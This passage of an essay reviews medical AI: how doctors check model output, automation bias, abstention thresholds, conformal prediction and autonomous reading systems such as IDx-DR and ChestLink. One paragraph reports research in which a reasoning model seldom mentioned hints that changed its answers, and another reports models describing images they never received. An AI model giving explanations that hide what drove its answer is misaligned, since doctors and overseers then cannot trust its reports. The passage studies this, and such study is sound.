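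The main difficulty with the causal view is that medicine's knowledge of causes is patchy, and a mistaken theory held with confidence can do a lot of harm, as it did with radical mastectomy. Defenders of the view can reply that choosing a treatment always involves a causal claim, even if unstated, because the doctor expects the patient to do better with it than without it. A randomised trial can support that claim without revealing the mechanism. If "causal model" means a well-tested estimate of a treatment's effect, the causal view and the reliability view require much the same evidence about treatments. They conflict only if the term means a full account of how the disease works, which doctors often lack too.

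### Whether someone must answer to the patient

An accurate system can still leave a patient with no one to appeal to. Thomas (2024), in *"AI will cure cancer" misunderstands both AI and medicine*, describes a woman in France whose food benefits fell because of an error in a computer program. An official agreed that the program was wrong but had no power to correct it. An American woman with cerebral palsy lost much of her home care to a software error, and it took a long court case to find out why. Neither case involved a diagnosis, but a patient who is refused an operation could end up in the same position. On this view, someone has to be able to hear the patient's objection, give reasons and change the decision.

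Critics of opaque models say that a doctor can't take responsibility for using a model if she doesn't know how it reached its result. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain. A doctor owes the patient an explanation of the treatments and their implications, and she can give that without explaining the algorithm.

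The comparison with MRI is limited because a radiologist can often see that a scan is blurred, whereas an estimate that chemotherapy will lower a woman's risk by four percentage points looks the same whether it is right or wrong. A doctor can still answer for relying on the estimate, but she should know which patients the developers tested the model on, what they measured and how often it was wrong, and she should be able to set the estimate aside. If she has neither this information nor that authority, naming her as responsible only gives the patient someone to blame.

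Véliz and colleagues also warn that an opaque program that recommends chemotherapy may have a built-in judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, which neither doctor nor patient can find. Durán and Jongsma had already argued that difficulties of this kind come from offering a single option, not from opacity, and that programs should rank several suitable treatments and list their risks. This seems right but incomplete. A readable model that returned only "chemotherapy" would leave the patient no better off, but a ranking also depends on somebody's values, so the patient needs to know the criteria behind it.

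Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. A patient deciding whether to have surgery would indeed have little use for information about how a network weighs pixels, and is more likely to ask what happens if she refuses.

### What each view would permit

The four views can be compared on two models described earlier: the pneumonia model that based its predictions partly on which hospital an X-ray came from, and Shamai and colleagues' model, which estimates the result of a gene test from a slide of breast tumour.

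| View | Pneumonia model | Chemotherapy model |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Use only where separate tests at each hospital show that it works | Use to estimate the gene score; no claim about benefit without a direct test |
| Inspection | No use until people can see and remove the hospital cue | Use only if no readable model does as well |
| Causal | No use of the hospital cue as evidence about a patient's lungs | Use as a substitute measurement, with treatment effects taken from trials |
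| Answerability | No use if the doctor can't say what the score is based on | Use if the doctor can explain the uncertainty and the woman can refuse |

The views differ mainly over how to discover the pneumonia model's fault. Someone who relied on the pooled AUC would have approved the model, but tests within each hospital gave much lower figures, so a claim of "demonstrated reliability" depends on how the model was tested. A defender of the reliability view could accept the model at Mount Sinai if its AUC there was good enough for a limited purpose, such as deciding which X-rays a radiologist reads first. Rudin would not, and her caution seems reasonable because researchers found further misleading cues within Mount Sinai.

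The chemotherapy model is a harder test for the inspection view. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Where women can get the gene test, her rule would probably favour the test, because its formula is a published weighted sum of gene activity. Where they can't, the alternative is to use clinical features, which identified high gene scores much less well than the model did. Her rule would then allow the model, though she would want developers to make a serious attempt at an interpretable one first.

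A doctor could honestly tell a woman that the model estimates the result of a gene test, that few of the women it rated low risk in the study had a high gene score, and that the evidence about treatment comes from trials of the gene test. None of the four views supports telling her that the model has shown she will benefit from chemotherapy.

### Whether general models supply what is missing

General models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 accept images and text together. Unlike a narrow mammography model, they can take a patient's history into account, discuss treatments and give reasons in ordinary language. These abilities do not necessarily mean that general models have the understanding narrow models lack.

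In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models could answer medical questions after the accompanying images were removed. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5's accuracy was about 81% with the image and 68% without it. Some of those questions can be answered from the text, so this result alone doesn't show a problem. But on a subset that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image, GPT-5 still got about 38% right without it, compared with 20% for guessing. It may have met the cases in training or picked up cues in the wording.

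The researchers also replaced images with ones that matched a different answer and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from about 83% to 52%, which suggests that it often followed the text when the image contradicted it. That would be a serious fault in a clinic, where a scan is useful because it may contradict what the doctor expects.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading general models would describe images nobody had given them, including signs of disease. The team also trained a model without any images, and it got the top score on a standard set of questions about chest X-rays. Like the model that recognised hospitals, it did well because the test contained a shortcut. These results reflect weaknesses in the tests as much as in the models, and newer models may do better. But a high score on questions about images is not enough to show that a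 model can read the images.

A model can also give a fluent explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed its answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. The questions were not specifically medical and the model is now old, but a doctor who reads a model's explanation faces the same problem as one who looks at a heat map.

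The evidence on treatment choices is more favourable to general models than many doctors assume. *Dr. ChatGPT is Getting Remarkably Good at Diagnosing Health Problems* (Parsons, 2026) argues that AI now rivals doctors at diagnosis but that doctors are still better at weighing treatments. It cites an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1 model correctly diagnosed 78% of difficult published cases and outperformed experienced doctors on real emergency patients, but it gives no measurements for treatment decisions.

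Researchers have tested whether general models can reason about managing a disease as well as naming it, and the results mostly suggest that they can. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) was a randomised trial in which 92 doctors worked through five written cases about what to do next. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43%, those without it 36%, and GPT-4 alone 44%. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the o1 study, used the same five cases, and a preview version of o1 scored above 80%. Five cases are very few, and they were entirely in text. Experts also wrote the scoring guide, so the score measures agreement with experts rather than what happened to patients.

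Parsons has a better argument in his example of Tomás, a 68-year-old man who chooses monitoring for a slow-growing prostate cancer. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which is a greater threat to his life than the cancer, and he has seen radiotherapy leave a friend much weaker. A general model could probably reach the same decision if someone typed in all of this. But whoever writes a test case has already picked out the relevant facts, while Tomás's doctor knows about his heart and his friend because she has looked after him for years.

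## What a doctor's check adds, and how it fails

A doctor may know things about a patient that are missing from a model's input, and hospitals and regulators count on this when they ask a doctor to review the model's output. The review helps only if the doctor tends to be right in the cases where the model is wrong.

### When both miss the same case

Suppose a model misses 5% of lung nodules (small growths that may be early cancers), a radiologist misses 10%, and the hospital follows up anything that either of them reports. The pair then misses only the nodules that both miss:

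share missed by both = share the model misses × share of those that the radiologist also misses

Suppose a model misses 5% of nodules and a radiologist misses 10%. If their errors are independent, she misses 10% of the nodules that the model missed, so together they miss 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of all nodules. If she always follows the model, she misses every nodule that it missed, and together they miss 5%, the same as the model alone, even though she has reviewed every scan.

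Most real pairs probably fall in between, for two reasons. Faint nodules behind a rib are hard for anyone to see, so the model and the radiologist will often miss the same ones even if she never sees its output. And if she does see that the model found nothing, she may search less carefully. A hospital can reduce the second problem, but not the first, by changing when she sees the output.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten readers from the British breast screening service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cases less often and more briefly when the AI had not flagged the cancer. If the same rates roughly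 held for lung nodules, a radiologist and an AI that misses 5% of nodules would together miss about 1.5% of them when the radiologist reads without the AI's output (0.05 × 0.29), and about 3% when she sees it (0.05 × 0.61). The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the effect in ordinary work may well be smaller.

Following up anything that either the radiologist or the model reports also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans and their errors are independent, the hospital will follow up 19% of healthy people. Following up only what both report would cut false alarms to 1% but miss 14.5% of the nodules. To do better than either rule, the radiologist has to judge which reading is correct when hers and the model's differ.

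### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

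*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar test with brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 scans, once with AI marks and once without. Some of the marks pointed to harmless variations in the arteries. The last two columns of the table show how often readers correctly rated those scans as unremarkable.

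| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures show that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but not how often this happens in practice. The study used a far higher share of wrong suggestions than systems in clinical use produce, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The radiologists also never read mammograms without suggestions, which the researchers acknowledged as a limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Part of the gap between the two columns may therefore come from correct suggestions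 raising the first figure.

The aneurysm study does include reading without AI, and its very experienced readers were unaffected by the false marks. But each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

Doctors also follow wrong advice from people. In another experiment covered by *Augmentation or erosion?*, the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers said it came from an AI system or a human expert.

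Training may not remove the problem. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model's suggestions available. The doctors who were shown suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

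### Giving good advice too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite fault, based on an experiment with 227 radiologists and chest X-rays of 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of several findings, sometimes with an AI model's probabilities and sometimes without. In some cases they also had the patient's clinical history, which the model never used. Because many of these findings have no definitive test, the researchers compared the estimates with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

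The model's AUC was 0.85 for the two main findings, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the model's estimates with the radiologists' reached 0.88. Seeing the model's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the model's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. This is evidence that doctors can contribute information that an image model lacks.

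Agarwal's team estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(factor by which the AI's output changes the odds) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

Someone who combined independent evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the model's output (b) and their own assessment (d). The estimates from the experiment were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, and the model's output is independent evidence that should multiply those odds by 9. The correct probability is then 69%, but with the weights from the experiment she would arrive at 34%.

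With this mistake alone, the model would still help, but less than it could. The radiologists also treated the model's output as independent of what they saw, although both came from the same X-ray. This can push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding and the model gives a patient a probability of 30%. By itself, that is a reason to think the finding is more likely than usual. But if the radiologist can see an obvious shadow, and the model usually gives such shadows 80%, then 30% is a reason to doubt the finding.

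The radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the model gave a probability between 20% and 60%, although on average they should have lowered them. The model's output made them less accurate in this uncertain range and more accurate when it gave a very low probability, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

A doctor can give too little weight to correct advice and still be misled by wrong advice. A radiologist who shifts her judgement a third of the way towards every suggestion gains too little from the correct ones and still loses accuracy on the wrong ones. To avoid both errors, she would have to know which suggestions to trust.

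Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how the radiologists behaved, a hospital would do best to give most cases either to the model alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. This conclusion also depends on the tool, a 2019 model that gave probabilities without marking anything on the image. In MASAI, where radiologists could see marks around suspicious spots and used the software for over a year, those with AI support found more cancers.

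### Differences between doctors

Even when the average effect is near zero, AI can help some doctors and harm the performance of others. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed data from 140 of the radiologists in the same experiment, across 15 findings. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a reduction of 1.4. Errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so the effect was large enough to change some radiologists' rank among their colleagues.

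Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from the AI. Radiologists who were less accurate without it did not reliably gain more from it either, even though they had more room to improve.

Yu's team measured each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another. Using separate cases matters because a radiologist who does badly on one set, partly through bad luck, will probably do better on the same cases the second time, with or without AI. When the team used the same cases for both measurements, weaker radiologists appeared to gain more, but this strong association had nothing to do with the AI.

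The size of the model's error was a better predictor. When the model's probability was within 20 points of the experts', the radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points. The model was that far off in only 371 assessments, compared with more than 176,000 in which it was within 20 points.

These results do not necessarily contradict the studies in which experience protected readers. An experienced radiologist may resist wrong advice but also ignore some right advice, so her overall benefit could be the same as a beginner's. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin, which found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from AI. Yu and colleagues suggest that hospitals measure how each radiologist performs with and without a tool before deciding who should use it.

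### Working without the software

Long use of a model may also affect how well doctors work without it. Budzyń and colleagues examined this at four Polish colonoscopy centres in a 2025 study, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. They compared colonoscopies done without polyp-marking software in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

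Chance would not easily explain a fall this large, but the study was not randomised. The patients examined without the software in the second period may have differed from those in the first, or detection may have changed with the season or for some other reason. The odds ratio for finding an adenoma was 0.73 from the raw counts and 0.69 after adjustment for recorded differences. Adjustment therefore did not weaken the result, though it can't correct for anything the centres did not record.

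Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose enough skill to lower their detection rate by a fifth. They may instead have become less attentive when no marks appeared, which a change of habit might reverse. The study did not test whether their performance recovered.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, whose search ran until August 2026, counts this as the only direct evidence of the effect. A prospective trial is a better test because researchers can decide in advance which examinations to compare. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial among endoscopists with different levels of experience.

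If the software were always running, a decline in doctors' unaided detection might do little harm on most days. It would matter when the software failed, when a patient went to a clinic without it, or when the software missed a polyp. A doctor who has come to rely on the software's marks is less likely to find a missed polyp herself. The decline could also distort research. If doctors have used the software for months, a trial that compares their examinations with and without it may overstate its benefit, because their unaided work has become worse.

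### When the doctor sees the output

Hospitals can influence these problems by choosing when the doctor sees the model's output. If she sees it from the start, she can look at a suspicious area immediately, but the output can also affect her whole reading. The false marks in the aneurysm study and the missed cancers in the eye-tracking experiment show how this arrangement can go wrong.

The second option is to show the output only after the doctor has reached her own conclusion. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, note that MASAI used this order for the software's marks. Radiologists did, however, see the risk score from the start.

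The alert in the German PRAIM study also appeared only after the radiologist had judged an exam unremarkable. Of the alerts that radiologists accepted, roughly one in five led to a cancer diagnosis. Because this kind of alert can only add recalls, it can reduce missed cancers but not false alarms.

A doctor who forms an opinion first may still weigh the AI's advice poorly afterwards. Agarwal's estimates of how radiologists used the AI include 35 who always judged each case before seeing its output. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, asked trainee radiologists why they had changed their assessments after seeing an AI system's output. When they changed a mammogram's category, their reasons were fairly evenly split between a finding they had overlooked, greater trust in the AI than in themselves, and other or unclear reasons.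 When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI, but a trainee who becomes more confident without looking at the image again has no new evidence.

A third option is to use the model as a separate reader. Neither the model nor the radiologist influences the other's first reading, so their errors stay as independent as the images allow. In the German screening unit that Lehnen and colleagues studied in 2026, software used as a third reader flagged about ten cancers that both radiologists had missed, while the radiologists found 13 that the software had missed. When the readings disagree, a group of radiologists has to decide whether to believe the software, which is difficult because a cancer that only the software flagged is often hard to see.

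The model can also sort the worklist. In MASAI, the risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read an exam. Sorting can save time in emergencies. A randomised trial in four American stroke centres, also described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, tested software that detects a blocked artery on a brain scan and alerts the team. Among 243 treated patients, the alerts helped doctors begin removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner. The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better.

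A worklist label is also advice. Some radiologists in PRAIM read exams tagged as normal quickly, which saves time but means that a cancer in a wrongly tagged exam gets less attention. Hiding the tag would only partly help if the software still put those exams at the end of the list, because radiologists would soon work out what that position meant.

These studies mostly compare one arrangement with ordinary reading, so they do not show which arrangement is best. The independent-error calculation supports keeping the first readings separate when the main aim is to avoid missed disease. This takes more of the radiologist's time than letting the software clear or prioritise cases.

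### Why treatment advice is harder to check

A radiologist can check a spot that software marks on a mammogram by looking at it. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that this is why AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, where checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. Its example is a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why the doctors gained so little, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

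A treatment recommendation is even harder to check than a diagnosis. If a radiologist recalls a woman because of a marked spot, further imaging or a biopsy usually shows within weeks whether the suspicion was right. The radiologist gets slower and less complete feedback on cleared scans, since a missed cancer may take years to appear. Even so, a later test can often settle whether cancer was present.

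Suppose instead that a model advises against chemotherapy for a woman with breast cancer. It may take ten years to learn whether the cancer returns, and by then the hospital may have replaced the model. Even then, nobody will know what would have happened if she had had chemotherapy.

A doctor can't easily learn from a series of patients either. Suppose the advice is wrong for 100 women, and going without chemotherapy raises their risk of recurrence from 10% to 14%. On average, 14 of them would have a recurrence instead of 10. But even at a 10% risk, chance would produce 14 or more recurrences about one time in eight, so their doctor would have little reason to suspect the model. The other 86 women, who stayed well, could each seem to confirm the advice.

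Doctors can fail to notice that a model performs poorly even when the outcomes it predicts are common and appear fairly quickly. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. An evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time and could not tell how the model performed overall.

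Researchers who run experiments on treatment advice also need a way to decide which advice is wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, scored trainees' choice of management separately from their reading of the image. Separate scores are useful because a doctor can read an image correctly and still accept a bad plan. But the researchers judged each choice against a reference plan, so the score can't show whether a patient would have done better with a different plan.

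A doctor can check part of a treatment recommendation. She can confirm that the slide belongs to the right patient, that the patient resembles those in the trials, and that the recommendation accounts for conditions such as severe heart disease. She can also ask what the patient wants. But she can't tell from one patient whether chemotherapy would lower the risk of recurrence by four percentage points or not at all, so she has to rely on the trials for that.

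## Cases an AI system may close without a doctor

A few AI systems may close a case without a doctor looking at it. They close only selected cases and pass the rest to a person. Whether that is safe depends on how a system selects its cases, how many of them it gets wrong and how soon anyone would notice the mistakes.

### Deciding only the confident cases

Abstention means that a model leaves a case for a person to decide. A mammography model usually needs two thresholds for this. It reports an exam as normal if the score is below the lower threshold and raises an alarm if it is above the upper one. A radiologist decides everything in between. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) traces abstention to C. K. Chow's "reject option", which formalised the trade-off between errors and abstentions.

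A programme can set the lower threshold by comparing costs, as it does when deciding whom to recall. Assuming that a radiologist would find any cancer present, the model should clear an exam with probability p of cancer when

p < cost of a reading / cost of a missed cancer

A screening programme that considers a missed cancer 5,000 times as bad as an extra reading should let the model clear only exams with a probability of cancer below 0.02%. With a higher threshold, the model clears more exams and misses more cancers. Eisemann and colleagues report that in the German PRAIM study, the software tagged 56.7% of exams as normal, including 45 of the 2,881 cancers found at screening, or 1.6%. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study of 30,724 stored Norwegian exams in which AI triage could have cut radiologists' reading by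 about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

A model that is less accurate than a radiologist overall can still be useful on the cases where its confidence is high. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested an earlier version of Vara's software on old German mammograms from two sites that had supplied no training data. When the software decided every case, its sensitivity was 84.6% and its specificity 91.3%, against 87.2% and 93.4% for a single radiologist. When it decided only the high-confidence cases and a radiologist read the rest, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher and specificity 1.0 point higher than for the radiologist alone, and the software correctly cleared 63.0% of exams.

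The gain in sensitivity must have come from the upper threshold, since clearing an exam can't find a cancer. The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every alert, but in PRAIM they accepted only about half the alerts they saw. The test also left out interval cancers, so its results exclude tumours that both the software and the original radiologists missed. Vara funded the study.

Abstention also requires the model's confidence to predict its accuracy. When Chapagai and colleagues tested their chest X-ray network on images from Hanoi, 56.6% of its positive calls were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, which is still far too high for a system working alone.

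### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for attaching a guarantee to a model's output. Instead of one label, it gives each image a set of labels, and the guarantee is that the set contains the true label at least a chosen share of the time:

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.1, at least 90% of the sets contain the right answer on average. This percentage is called coverage.

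1. Take 999 images with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training.
2. For each one, note the score the model gave to the correct label.
3. Sort these scores and take the 100th lowest as the cut-off.
4. For a new image, put every label that scores at least the cut-off into the set.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 999, the score of its true label is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th. It falls below the cut-off only if it ranks among the lowest 100, which has a probability of 10%. This holds for any model, even a bad one, although a bad model will produce many sets with several labels.

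The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means roughly that the new cases and the calibration cases could be shuffled together without changing the probabilities. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested what happens when this assumption fails. They trained and calibrated a model to find tumours on tissue slides from three clinics. Coverage reached the guaranteed level at those clinics but fell short at two others, and also when only the proportion of tumour images changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee, but a hospital needs correct diagnoses for those images.

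Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all patients. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a skin model with 92% coverage for white patients, who make up 95% of the total, and 62% for black patients. Its overall coverage is still above 90%. In their own tests on skin images, the prediction sets contained the right answer more often than promised for common moles and less often for melanoma. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports the same pattern in forecasts for Alzheimer's disease, where coverage was lower than promised for people with a high-risk gene variant. Calibrating separately for such groups helped, except in the rarest ones, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases.

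Overall coverage is especially misleading in breast screening because few of the women have cancer. If 6.2 of every 1,000 have it, software that labels every woman "normal" is correct for 99.4% of them, which gives it 99.4% coverage, but it misses every cancer. A screening programme would need a separate coverage guarantee for women with cancer, calibrated on enough cancers of the relevant kinds.

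Some researchers have automated the cases in which the prediction set contains a single label. Mehrtens and colleagues explain why this is a mistake. A model that chooses between "benign" and "malignant" with 90% coverage could give both labels in 90% of cases and a single, wrong label in the other 10%. The coverage guarantee would hold, but every automated decision would be wrong. Real models rarely behave this badly, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out. A developer who wants to automate confident cases should instead set a limit on the error rate among those cases and test it on labelled data. Testing a strict limit takes a lot of data.

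### Learning when to defer

A model's confidence does not show whether a doctor would do better, because a case that is hard for the model may be even harder for the doctor. A method called learning to defer addresses this by training a second program, a router, to choose which of the two to trust. The router learns from cases for which researchers know the model's output, the doctor's decision and the correct answer.

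Google DeepMind (2023) developed CoDoC, a system that decides whether to accept an AI model's reading or defer to a doctor. In one simulation with stored British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25%. The company described the settings as hypothetical, and CoDoC did not affect any patient's care.

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, ran a newer test with real radiologists' readings of the same 324 chest X-rays used in Agarwal's experiment on how radiologists use AI advice. The AI alone was correct for 92.0% of findings and the radiologists for 91.9%. An ordinary router, which chose between the two, was no more accurate than the AI alone, at 92.0%. When the router could also choose to have a radiologist read the image with the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the router sent 38.2% of cases to a radiologist.

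The gain is large, but it doesn't show that the router recognised difficult images. The best version never used the image, and it did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding. In effect, it learned which reader was best for each finding, such as pneumonia or a fracture. That could be useful to a hospital, but it is much simpler than identifying individual patients for whom the AI is wrong. The researchers also had to pool the radiologists into one composite reader, so the result doesn't apply directly to any individual doctor. The three-option router reached 98.8% and 96.9% on two larger collections, but the AI-assisted readings in those collections were simulated.

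### What no known misses can prove

If a system clears 10,000 mammograms and thorough follow-up finds no cancer in any of the women, its true miss rate could still be about 3 in 10,000.

If the chance of a miss is p for each cleared case, and cases are independent, the probability of no misses among n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

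(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If an AI system clears a set of cases without a miss, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate among cleared cases is about three divided by the number of cases. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 mammograms, the limit is 0.03%. At that rate, a national programme that cleared a million mammograms a year would miss 300 cancers a year. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 cleared cases without a miss.

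In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 exams tagged as normal, or 1.7 per 10,000. At that rate, a batch of 10,000 would contain no such cancers about 18% of the time, so a clean audit of that size is weak evidence of improvement. Likewise, a model that clears none of the 100 known cancers in a test set may still clear up to 3% of similar cancers in use.

These limits account only for chance. They are valid only if future patients resemble past ones and somebody would have found each miss. If nobody has followed the women up, a record of no known misses proves almost nothing.

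### IDx-DR and diabetic eye disease

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office take four photographs, and the system reports whether it has detected more than mild disease. If it has, the patient should see an eye specialist. The system gives no diagnosis if the photographs are too poor.

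In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system at ten primary care sites. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and could analyse 819. The reference standard was strong, because expert photographers took wider images and scans of the retina's thickness. The system detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild diabetic eye disease, an adjusted sensitivity of 87.2%, and its adjusted specificity was 90.7%. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, but an outside reading centre graded the reference images.

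Of the 581 people the system cleared, 25 had the disease, or about one in 23. This is far higher than the 1.7 per 10,000 found in PRAIM, partly because the trial deliberately enrolled extra people at high risk. It may still be acceptable, because the system detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and many patients would otherwise have no exam. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye exams.

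In the same trial, the system gave no result for 33 people with poor photographs, 10 of whom had the disease. It gave negative results to six people with a sign of possible glaucoma and 13 with changes that can precede macular degeneration, another eye disease. It was not meant to detect those conditions, but a patient who gets a negative result may well think that her eyes are healthy.

Later results vary. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of diabetic eye disease, describes a test of version 2.0 on patients in a Dutch diabetes programme. Sensitivity was 91% by one set of grading criteria and 68% by another. For sight-threatening disease it was about 62% to 64%, much lower than in the American trial. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* reports that sensitivity and specificity both fell when the researchers counted patients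 whose eyes the staff could not photograph or the system could not analyse.

### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, developed by the Lithuanian company Oxipit and now owned by Sectra, reports a chest X-ray as normal without a radiologist when its confidence is high enough, and leaves the rest to a person. It is certified in Europe for autonomous use.

According to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*, Oxipit said that ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays in pilot use with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors. If specialists had checked 500,000 films that ChestLink cleared and found no such errors, the rule of three would imply a very low error rate. But 500,000 is the number of X-rays processed, most of which ChestLink probably left to radiologists, and someone had to judge which errors were clinically relevant.

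According to Oxipit's summary of a Finnish study, researchers ran ChestLink on 9,579 stored X-rays from primary care, of which a panel judged 4,644 to be normal. The summary gives a sensitivity of 99.8% for abnormal films and a specificity of 36.4%. At those rates, ChestLink would have cleared about 1,700 films, or 18% of the total, including about ten abnormal ones. Oxipit says that none of the missed findings was critical.

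*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) says that studies of autonomous reporting systems have found sensitivities above 99% and specificities between 28% and 67%. It also notes that there is no agreed definition of "normal". A healed rib fracture may count as abnormal in one study and unremarkable in another, which changes both the error rate and the amount of work saved.

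Closing a case may also be a mistake even when the system has correctly read the X-ray as normal. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. A radiologist can recommend the scan after reading the doctor's request, which isn't available to software that sees only the image.

Oxipit addresses local differences by introducing the system in stages. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes a first stage on the hospital's stored images, a second in which people monitor preliminary reports, and then autonomous use. This is sensible because the first two stages can reveal a bad threshold before anyone depends on it.

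### Vara and normal mammograms

On 2 September 2026, Vara announced a European certificate for what it calls autonomous triage. Its software may report a clearly normal screening mammogram without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist still reads every other exam. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* adds that the certificate covers only organised screening and excludes women with symptoms. Excluding them makes sense because cancer is much more common among women who have found a lump.

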